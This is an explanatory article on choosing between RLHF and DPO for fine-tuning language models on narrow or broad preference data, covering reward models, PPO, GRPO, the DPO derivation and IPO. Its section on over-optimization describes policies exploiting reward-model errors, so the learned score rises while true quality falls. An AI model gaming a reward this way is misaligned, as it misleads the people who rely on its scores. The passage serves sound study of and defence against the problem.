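# Choosing between RLHF and DPO for fine-tuning a language model on targeted or broad instruction-following data

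## What are the two methods, and what makes instruction data targeted or broad?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use them late in training, once the model can write fluently and roughly follow instructions. Both methods can use the same data, but they use it differently. Whether the data is narrow or varied may affect which method to pick, though published advice on this is contradictory.

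A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability based on everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a distribution over responses to a prompt. During training, researchers call this distribution the policy. All the training described below moves probability from some responses to others.

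Pretraining teaches a model only to predict text, mostly from the web, not to do what a user asks. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response, and training raises the probability of those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made RLHF famous.

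A demonstration shows only a good response, while a preference pair contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, documentation for an open-source training library, gives a simple example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

### Where the comparisons come from

A developer who has only instructions and good answers cannot start either method. The Hugging Face page lists conversions between dataset types, and preference pairs are easy to turn into demonstrations by deleting the rejected responses. The page lists no conversion the other way, because demonstrations lack a second response and a judgment of which is better. A person or a model has to supply both.

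Preference pairs can come from people ranking responses. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so a fair share of such labels reflect taste or mistakes. Reusing demonstrations is cheaper. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 pairs over 2,243 prompts. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the chosen response and a model wrote the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs could learn to tell human prose from machine prose, as well as good responses from bad ones.

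Another model can also judge responses. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score about 256,000 of them. For some instructions, a short program can check whether a response complies. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) worked with constraints such as a maximum number of sentences. They sampled responses from five models and paired a chosen response that met every constraint in the prompt with a rejected one that broke at least one. With up to five constraints per prompt, the best of the five models met them all only 26% of the time, so chosen responses were harder to obtain than rejected ones.

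Developers mix these routes. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 pairs for a single model. A reward model scored the writing samples, and people built and annotated the pairs on instruction constraints. For safety, the developers paired a refusal they had induced from the model with its ordinary response.

### The two methods

RLHF has two stages. Developers first use the preference pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, which is higher for the kind of response that judges chose. In the second stage, the policy generates new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally PPO, makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The prompts for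 this stage need no labels (Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000), and the human comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

DPO drops the reward model, and in its standard form the policy generates no responses during training. For each stored pair, training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the same two probabilities under the reference model. In practice, this is much like supervised fine-tuning with two responses per example.

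RLHF and DPO can use the same file of preference pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the structure of the data as identical, but notes that the policy trains on its own current responses under PPO and on a fixed collection under DPO. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that some people use "RLHF" for any training on human preferences, including DPO. Raschka reserves the term for the two-stage method, which is the useful convention when comparing it with DPO.

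With narrow data, a program can sometimes check whether a response is correct, such as whether it stays within a word limit. Developers can then use the result as the reward and skip both the preference pairs and the reward model. Thinking Machines, an AI company, recommends pairwise feedback for tasks where no program can compute a simple test of correctness.

### Four things "broad" can mean

Preference data can be broad in several ways. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) divides the creation of a preference dataset into three distributions: the prompts, the responses to each prompt, and the preferences that determine which response is preferred. Any of these can be broad while the others are narrow. The requests users later send to the finished model can also be broad or narrow, and the dataset doesn't determine which.

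Instruction data is usually called broad when its prompts are varied. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, sorted the prompts of several open preference datasets by task. In UltraFeedback, 49% of prompts ask for information, and the rest cover mathematics, coding, creative writing and other work. Another of the datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only coding prompts. But data that covers many subjects can still target a single skill. Pyatkin and colleagues built their prompts by adding constraints to instructions from a general-purpose collection. One of their examples is a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Such prompts cover as many subjects as ordinary chat, but every comparison depends on how well the responses follow the constraints.

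A fixed labelling budget forces a trade-off between variety of prompts and variety of responses to each prompt. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) held the budget fixed and compared 24,000 prompts with two responses each against 12,000 prompts with four. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, four responses scored higher on a reward model's scale, at 57.5 against 55.2. The models are small and old, and the training methods were neither RLHF nor DPO, so the result illustrates the trade-off but isn't enough to decide how to split a budget. More responses also don't guarantee more variety, since four samples from one model may be nearly identical. Cui and colleagues drew their four from a pool of 17 models for this reason.

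This kind of variety matters a lot for DPO. Researchers use "coverage" to mean how well the responses in a dataset represent those a trained policy might produce. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if the pairs contain nothing like the best responses to a prompt, the DPO loss has no explicit term that makes such responses more likely, however low the loss gets.

The number of quality criteria is separate from how broad the data is. GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback response on four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Narrow data often involves more than one criterion too. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a prompt with six constraints, A to F, where one response meets A, B, C and D and the other meets D, E and F. Marking the first response as chosen because it meets more constraints also wrongly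 trains the model to treat meeting E and F as bad.

Last come the requests that the finished model will meet. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model of 8 billion parameters with DPO on the coding dataset. Its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, and its score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-C fell from 55.0 to 45.1. For a coding assistant that is a good bargain, and for a general assistant perhaps a bad one, though the pairs are the same in both cases. (The loss isn't inevitable. A Qwen model of similar size gained on HumanEval from the same data, and its ARC-C score barely moved.)

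### Two example datasets

Two invented datasets, each close to a real one, make the four scales easier to apply.

The formatting set has 5,000 pairs of responses from the developer's own model, one pair per prompt. Each prompt has one or two constraints on length, layout or wording, and a program selects the preferred response. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar real set of about 5,000 prompts with 8,887 checkable constraints, or 1.78 per prompt. More than half of the constraints require a given phrase or a given number of paragraphs.

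The chat set has 60,000 pairs, again one per prompt, and covers whatever people ask a chatbot. It follows UltraFeedback, which has 63,967 instructions from six public datasets.

| Kind of breadth | Formatting set | Chat set |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of prompts | Many subjects, one skill | Many subjects, many skills |
| Variety of responses per prompt | Low: two samples from one model | Higher: two responses from a pool of 17 models |
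| Number of quality criteria | One or two per prompt, each pass or fail | Four, each a matter of degree |
| Requests the finished model will meet | A report-writing tool: similar tasks, some with new constraints | A public chatbot: nearly anything |

The entries for the formatting set could have been different. If the developer had sampled from five models, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, the responses would have been more varied even with the same prompts. And if the same 5,000 pairs had been used to train the public chatbot, the last row would be "nearly anything" for both.

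### Conflicting advice

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, recommend DPO for high-quality, diverse data and PPO for limited or biased data. Their decision table marks DPO as unsuitable for the limited or biased case. They argue that DPO can't explore beyond the fixed responses in its dataset, whereas PPO generates new ones and can find good responses that the dataset lacks. Their default for most developers, however, is SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

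Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give nearly the opposite rule in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. They recommend DPO when computing resources are limited and for "well-defined tasks with clear preference boundaries", and call classic RLHF essential for open-ended tasks, long tasks and complex reasoning. They say DPO overfits its training pairs and does poorly on prompts unlike them, while a separate reward model can learn general preferences and reduce the effect of bad labels.

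Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that practitioners typically reserve DPO for clean, high-quality data and models that already behave well. They consider DPO's sensitivity to label noise the main barrier to replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets. They plausibly attribute this sensitivity to the lack of a cap on the score DPO implicitly assigns to a response, which means one wrong label can change the policy a lot. They cite no source for their claim about what practitioners do.

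These rules conflict for both example datasets. The formatting set is small and its responses come from one model, which favors PPO under Raheja and Pochhi's rule. But its criteria are pass or fail and a program made the labels, which favors DPO under the other two surveys' rules. The chat set is large and diverse, which favors DPO under Raheja and Pochhi's rule, but it is also open-ended and probably noisy, which favors RLHF under the other two. There is some evidence for the noise. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with the chosen label in only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three similar datasets, though the reward model will have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

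The disagreement is partly about wording. Raheja and Pochhi say "diverse", and their argument concerns the variety of responses, while Xiao and colleagues are concerned with how clear the criteria are and how far later requests differ from the training prompts. A formatting set with responses from five strong models could therefore meet everyone's conditions for DPO. Label noise is separate from the four kinds of breadth. The disagreement over the chat set is harder to explain by wording, unless labels with 70–80% agreement don't count as "high-quality", in which case the set fails Raheja and Pochhi's own condition for DPO.

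All three works are surveys, so their conclusions are mostly inferred from theorems and other groups' experiments. Raschka recommends starting with SFT and DPO if the training setup is small or needs to be easy to inspect, and moving to RLHF when fresh responses, a reusable reward model or several sources of reward would justify the extra machinery. This rule does not depend on how broad the instruction data is.

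## How does RLHF train a model through a reward model?

Surveys that favor RLHF for open-ended work attribute its advantage to the reward model, which can learn a general preference from labelled pairs and apply it to responses that no labeller has seen. This helps only if the scores stay accurate as training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, but they often become less accurate.

### From comparisons to scores

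A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces the score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the supervised fine-tuned model. They kept it at 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

The labels record which response won but not by how much. To get from wins to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

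$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability. The probability that $y_1$ is preferred is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

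Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the reward model gets wrong have the most influence. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually make a single pass over the pairs to avoid overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted even in one pass when they shuffled all their pairs together, because each ranked response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training step.

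The Bradley-Terry assumption is convenient but sometimes false. Raheja and Pochhi note that people's preferences can be circular: response 1 beats 2 on accuracy, 2 beats 3 on tone, and 3 beats 1 on brevity. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. They also cite a result that pairwise labels can't reveal which groups of annotators want different things. Both problems are more likely in the chat set, which has four criteria, than in the formatting set, where one program makes every judgement. But the formatting set fits Bradley-Terry badly in another way. The program's judgements are deterministic, while Bradley-Terry gives the losing response some chance of winning at any finite score gap, so widening the gap keeps lowering the loss for as long as training runs.

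### What the policy is trained to maximize

In the second stage, the policy should earn high rewards without moving too far from the reference model. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

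This problem has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi give as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Each response's new probability is its original probability multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. With $\beta = 1$, response A gets a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69, B gets 0.3 × e = 0.82 and C gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing each weight by the sum, 4.71, gives the fourth column below.

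| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The optimal policy doesn't always give the best response. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that always answered A would get a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.31. The unchanged reference model scores 1.30. The policy in the table scores 1.55 because it gets most of the extra reward with only a fraction of the penalty. Halving $\beta$ halves the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the optimal policy puts nearly all the probability on A.

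Real prompts have too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$ by summing over them, so developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm to approach the optimum by trial and error.

### One PPO update

To begin an update, the policy generates a batch of new responses and the reward model scores them. The KL penalty is subtracted from these scores. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token.

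Next, the algorithm estimates each response's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. PPO gets the expectation from a value model, another network that predicts the remaining reward at each token. In the three-response example, the reference model's average reward is 1.3, so at the start of training the advantages of A, B and C are +0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. B's reward is positive, but training lowers its probability because it is below the average. Lambert explains that subtracting the expected reward as a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

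Finally, training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Taking several such steps on the same batch can wreck a policy, because the responses came from an older version of it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a limit. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

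$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Treat each response in the example as a single token. Once A has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, the formula goes flat and stops pushing it up, and once C has fallen from 0.2 to 0.16, it stops pushing C down. If an earlier step moved a token the wrong way, the formula still corrects it in full. After between one and four steps per batch, by Lambert's account, the policy writes new responses and the cycle repeats. At this pace A would need about three rounds to reach 0.78.

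The original PPO paper tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result found gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while training with no limit scored −0.39, which is worse than a random policy. These tasks are very different from language modeling, but they show the kind of failure that clipping is meant to prevent.

The KL penalty is still needed with clipping, because clipping only compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, and many small steps could still add up to an arbitrarily large change. The KL penalty compares the policy with the frozen reference model and grows as the policy moves away from it. In the example with $\beta = 1$, A's penalty reaches 0.45 at the optimum, which cuts its reward from 2 to 1.55. B and C are less likely than under the reference model, so their penalties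 are negative and raise their totals to 1.55 as well. Training settles at this point because the totals are equal and no response has an advantage over any other.

### What GRPO changes

GRPO drops the value model, which is typically the same size as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the advantage as the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four samples from the three-response example are A, A, B and C, the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Each A gets an advantage of +0.9, B gets −0.3 and C gets −1.5.

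GRPO uses the same clipped step as PPO. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward, and according to Lambert, many developers who train models to reason with GRPO-style methods turn the penalty off. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a report exceeds its word limit only because of a rambling last paragraph, GRPO makes the good opening less likely too, while PPO can in principle use its value model to give lower advantages only to the tokens in that last paragraph.

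Pass-or-fail rewards can also produce groups that the policy learns nothing from. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when every response in a group succeeds, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero. This matters for targeted data because a narrow skill can become easy quickly. A policy that meets a word limit 95% of the time will pass with all eight samples in about two-thirds of groups. *Rewarding the Unlikely* stores samples with nonzero advantages until there are enough for an update. A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, so the chat set would mostly avoid the problem. However, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, and when eight chat responses are about equally good, much of the difference will be noise from the reward model.

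### Labelled pairs and training prompts can differ

The second stage needs no labels, so its prompts can come from a different source than the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by labellers, but ran PPO only on customer prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* treats the PPO prompts as a separate ingredient from the preference data. It notes that most earlier work reused the reward model's prompts or took a generic pool of likely user requests.

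RLHF therefore has two prompt distributions where standard DPO has one, and each can be narrow or broad. The developer of the report-writing tool could fit a reward model to the broad chat set and run PPO only on requests for reports. Whether such targeting helps has to be tested by experiment, and the answer differs between single skills and general ability. The developer could also fit a reward model to the 5,000 formatting pairs and run PPO on 50,000 unlabelled chat prompts.

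The second plan is riskier because the reward model learns about length, layout and wording from the formatting pairs. It will still score responses to a request for advice with no constraints in it, and PPO will train the language model to increase that score, even though none of the labelled pairs show what a good answer to such a request looks like. Adding unlabelled prompts therefore helps only where the reward model generalizes to them.

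### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes even on familiar prompts. Researchers call this over-optimization. The learned score keeps rising, while true quality improves at first and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimized policy also scores higher on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people want.

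*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism with a poor response that starts with a probability of 0.02 and gets the highest reward by mistake. The three-response example can show the same thing. Add a response D with a reference probability of 0.001, taken from C. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 4. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

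| Policy | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.01 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.71 | 0.29 |

At first the policy improves by shifting from B and C to A, and the error barely matters. With a weaker penalty, the policy produces mostly D. A test on responses from the reference model would probably have missed the problem, because D appears only once in a thousand samples.

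Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held out 10% for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

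With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. One of their examples is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 answers, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top choice was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single questions are noisy, and with 30,000 answers the gold score for this one recovered.)

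For PPO, the average gold score followed $R = d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. By this formula, a policy loses everything it gained once its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL divergence. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were close to guessing. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The 5,000 formatting pairs would exceed the 2,000 threshold, though not by much. That threshold is for varied instructions and GPT-3 models, and a reward model that only has to learn about formatting may well need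 fewer comparisons.

The standard KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, as ending the run early would have, but it didn't improve the trade-off between gold score and distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings, and most of their PPO runs used no penalty.

The pattern also appears in newer training runs, even when responses are judged against written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with lists of such criteria, called rubrics. In a medical run, the gold score on questions unlike the training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

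Lambert calls over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, which seems right. A reward model that scores every response 5 points too high does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when they favor responses that the policy can find. Even a perfect check for one constraint can be a poor proxy for the quality of the whole response. For example, a program that counts words measures length without error, but it passes a response that meets the limit by leaving out half the content.

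One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to a small extent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had similarly predicted from their formula that the benefit would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

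A newer study asks how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\big(K,\; \log (pM)\big)}$$

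where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where $K$ equals $\log(pM)$, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

The best gold score at each data size fitted the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the best score as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, and they enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts. Some of the improvement they credit to more comparisons may come from a wider range of prompts.

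In the theory, breadth also matters through $p$, which should be lower for varied prompts because a comparison between two poems provides little information about a coding question. The chat set has 12 times as many pairs as the formatting set, which by itself would justify a KL budget larger by log 12, or about 2.5. But if $p$ were 12 times lower for the chat set, that set would support no more movement than the formatting set. The experiments varied $M$ and never measured $p$, so nobody knows how much of the larger dataset's advantage would remain.

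## How does DPO train a model without a reward model?

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model and then search by trial and error for the policy that scores highest under it. DPO avoids this search by using a formula that links each reward function to its optimal policy. Training adjusts the policy directly until its corresponding reward function agrees with the preference labels.

### Deriving the loss

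Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Its solution $\pi^*$, which the RLHF section introduced, multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by the total $Z(x)$. To see why this is the optimum, use the solution to rewrite the objective. For any policy $\pi$, it equals

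$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. (Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, writes out every line of the algebra.)

The second step turns the formula for $\pi^*$ around to express the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

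$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

A response has a high reward if the optimal policy makes it much more likely than the reference model did. The reward also depends on $Z(x)$, which is infeasible to compute for real prompts. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Because both responses answer the same prompt, their rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, which cancels.

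What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Each response then has a score that researchers call the implicit reward. It is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and under the reference model:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

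Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward plugged in. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each of the two models.

Leaving out $Z(x)$ loses no generality, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift can turn any reward function into an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Without $Z(x)$, implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

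The three-response example from the RLHF section confirms the derivation. With $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 4.71 and its logarithm is 1.55.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus 1.55, so the margin between A and B is 1.0, the same as their true reward difference. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on the pair "A over B" is 0.693. At the optimal policy, the loss is 0.313.

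A larger margin would lower the loss on that label further, so training stops at a margin of 1.0 only because other labels prefer B. When the reward difference is 1, judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. The average loss over labels in that proportion is lowest at a margin of exactly 1.0.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

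$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The term in square brackets raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's. The $\sigma$ term sets the weight of the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.88 if the implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher by 2, and 0.12 if it ranks the chosen response higher by 2. Pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly therefore get more weight in the update.

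In the example, this weighting makes training settle at the correct margin of 1.0. There, the 73% of labels that favor A each have a weight of 0.27, and the 27% that favor B each have a weight of 0.73, so their effects cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response truly wins more often than the current policy implies.

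The weighting treats a pair with a wrong label the same as a pair that the policy has yet to learn. If the policy has correctly learned to rank one kind of response 2 points above another, a flipped label on such a pair gets about seven times the weight of a correct one. Reward models have the same weakness, but in DPO the mislabeled pair changes the policy directly.

Removing the weighting gives worse results. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When asked to summarize a forum post, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weighting, lowering a rejected response's log-probability further always improves the training objective.

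The constant $\beta$ determines how large a change in probability corresponds to one point of reward. To create an implicit reward gap of 1, training must multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Spread evenly over a 200-token response, a factor of 22,000 is a change of only about 5% per token.

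Lambert describes $\beta$ as fixing the trade-off between reward and KL divergence in advance, whereas a reinforcement learning run depends on its latest batches. This is true of the solution DPO aims for, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. The loss has no term that measures the policy's divergence, so how far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after a delay, during which developers discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

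The choice of reference model matters too. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses in each pair. When the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to make it resemble the source of the data. The formatting set from the introduction fits the original recipe because its responses come from the developer's own model. The chat set's responses come from a pool of 17 models, so it would probably need the extra fine-tuning.

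### Labels that only go one way

Real datasets rarely have a hundred judgements of the same two responses. The formatting set and the chat set have one pair per prompt and one label per pair, so each chosen response has won 100% of its recorded comparisons. As in reward model training, the loss on such labels keeps falling as the margin grows. The table shows this for the pair "A over B" with $\beta = 1$, and its last column covers IPO (identity preference optimization), a variant designed to fix the problem.

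| Log-ratio margin | DPO loss | DPO weight | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 20.25 |

DPO keeps pushing the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses apart, though the push weakens as the gap grows. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, the optimal DPO policy gives the loser zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. They also trained a tiny policy with three possible responses on three labels: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on always answering a, at every strength of regularization they tried.

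Developers don't train language models for that long on three labels, so $\beta$ still matters in practice. The weight falls to 0.27 at a log-ratio margin of 1 when $\beta = 1$, and at a margin of 10 when $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further before the weight shrinks, though how far it moves also depends on when the developer stops training.

RLHF reward models are trained on the same one-way labels. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF handles them better because developers regularize the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

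IPO replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared error:

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $m$ is the log-ratio margin from the table, which equals the implicit reward gap divided by $\beta$. The margin now has a target, 0.5 when $\beta = 1$, and overshooting it raises the loss. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one always wins, IPO trains the model to give the winner 62% of the probability when $\beta = 1$ and 99% when $\beta = 0.1$. DPO pushes the winner's share toward 100% in both cases.

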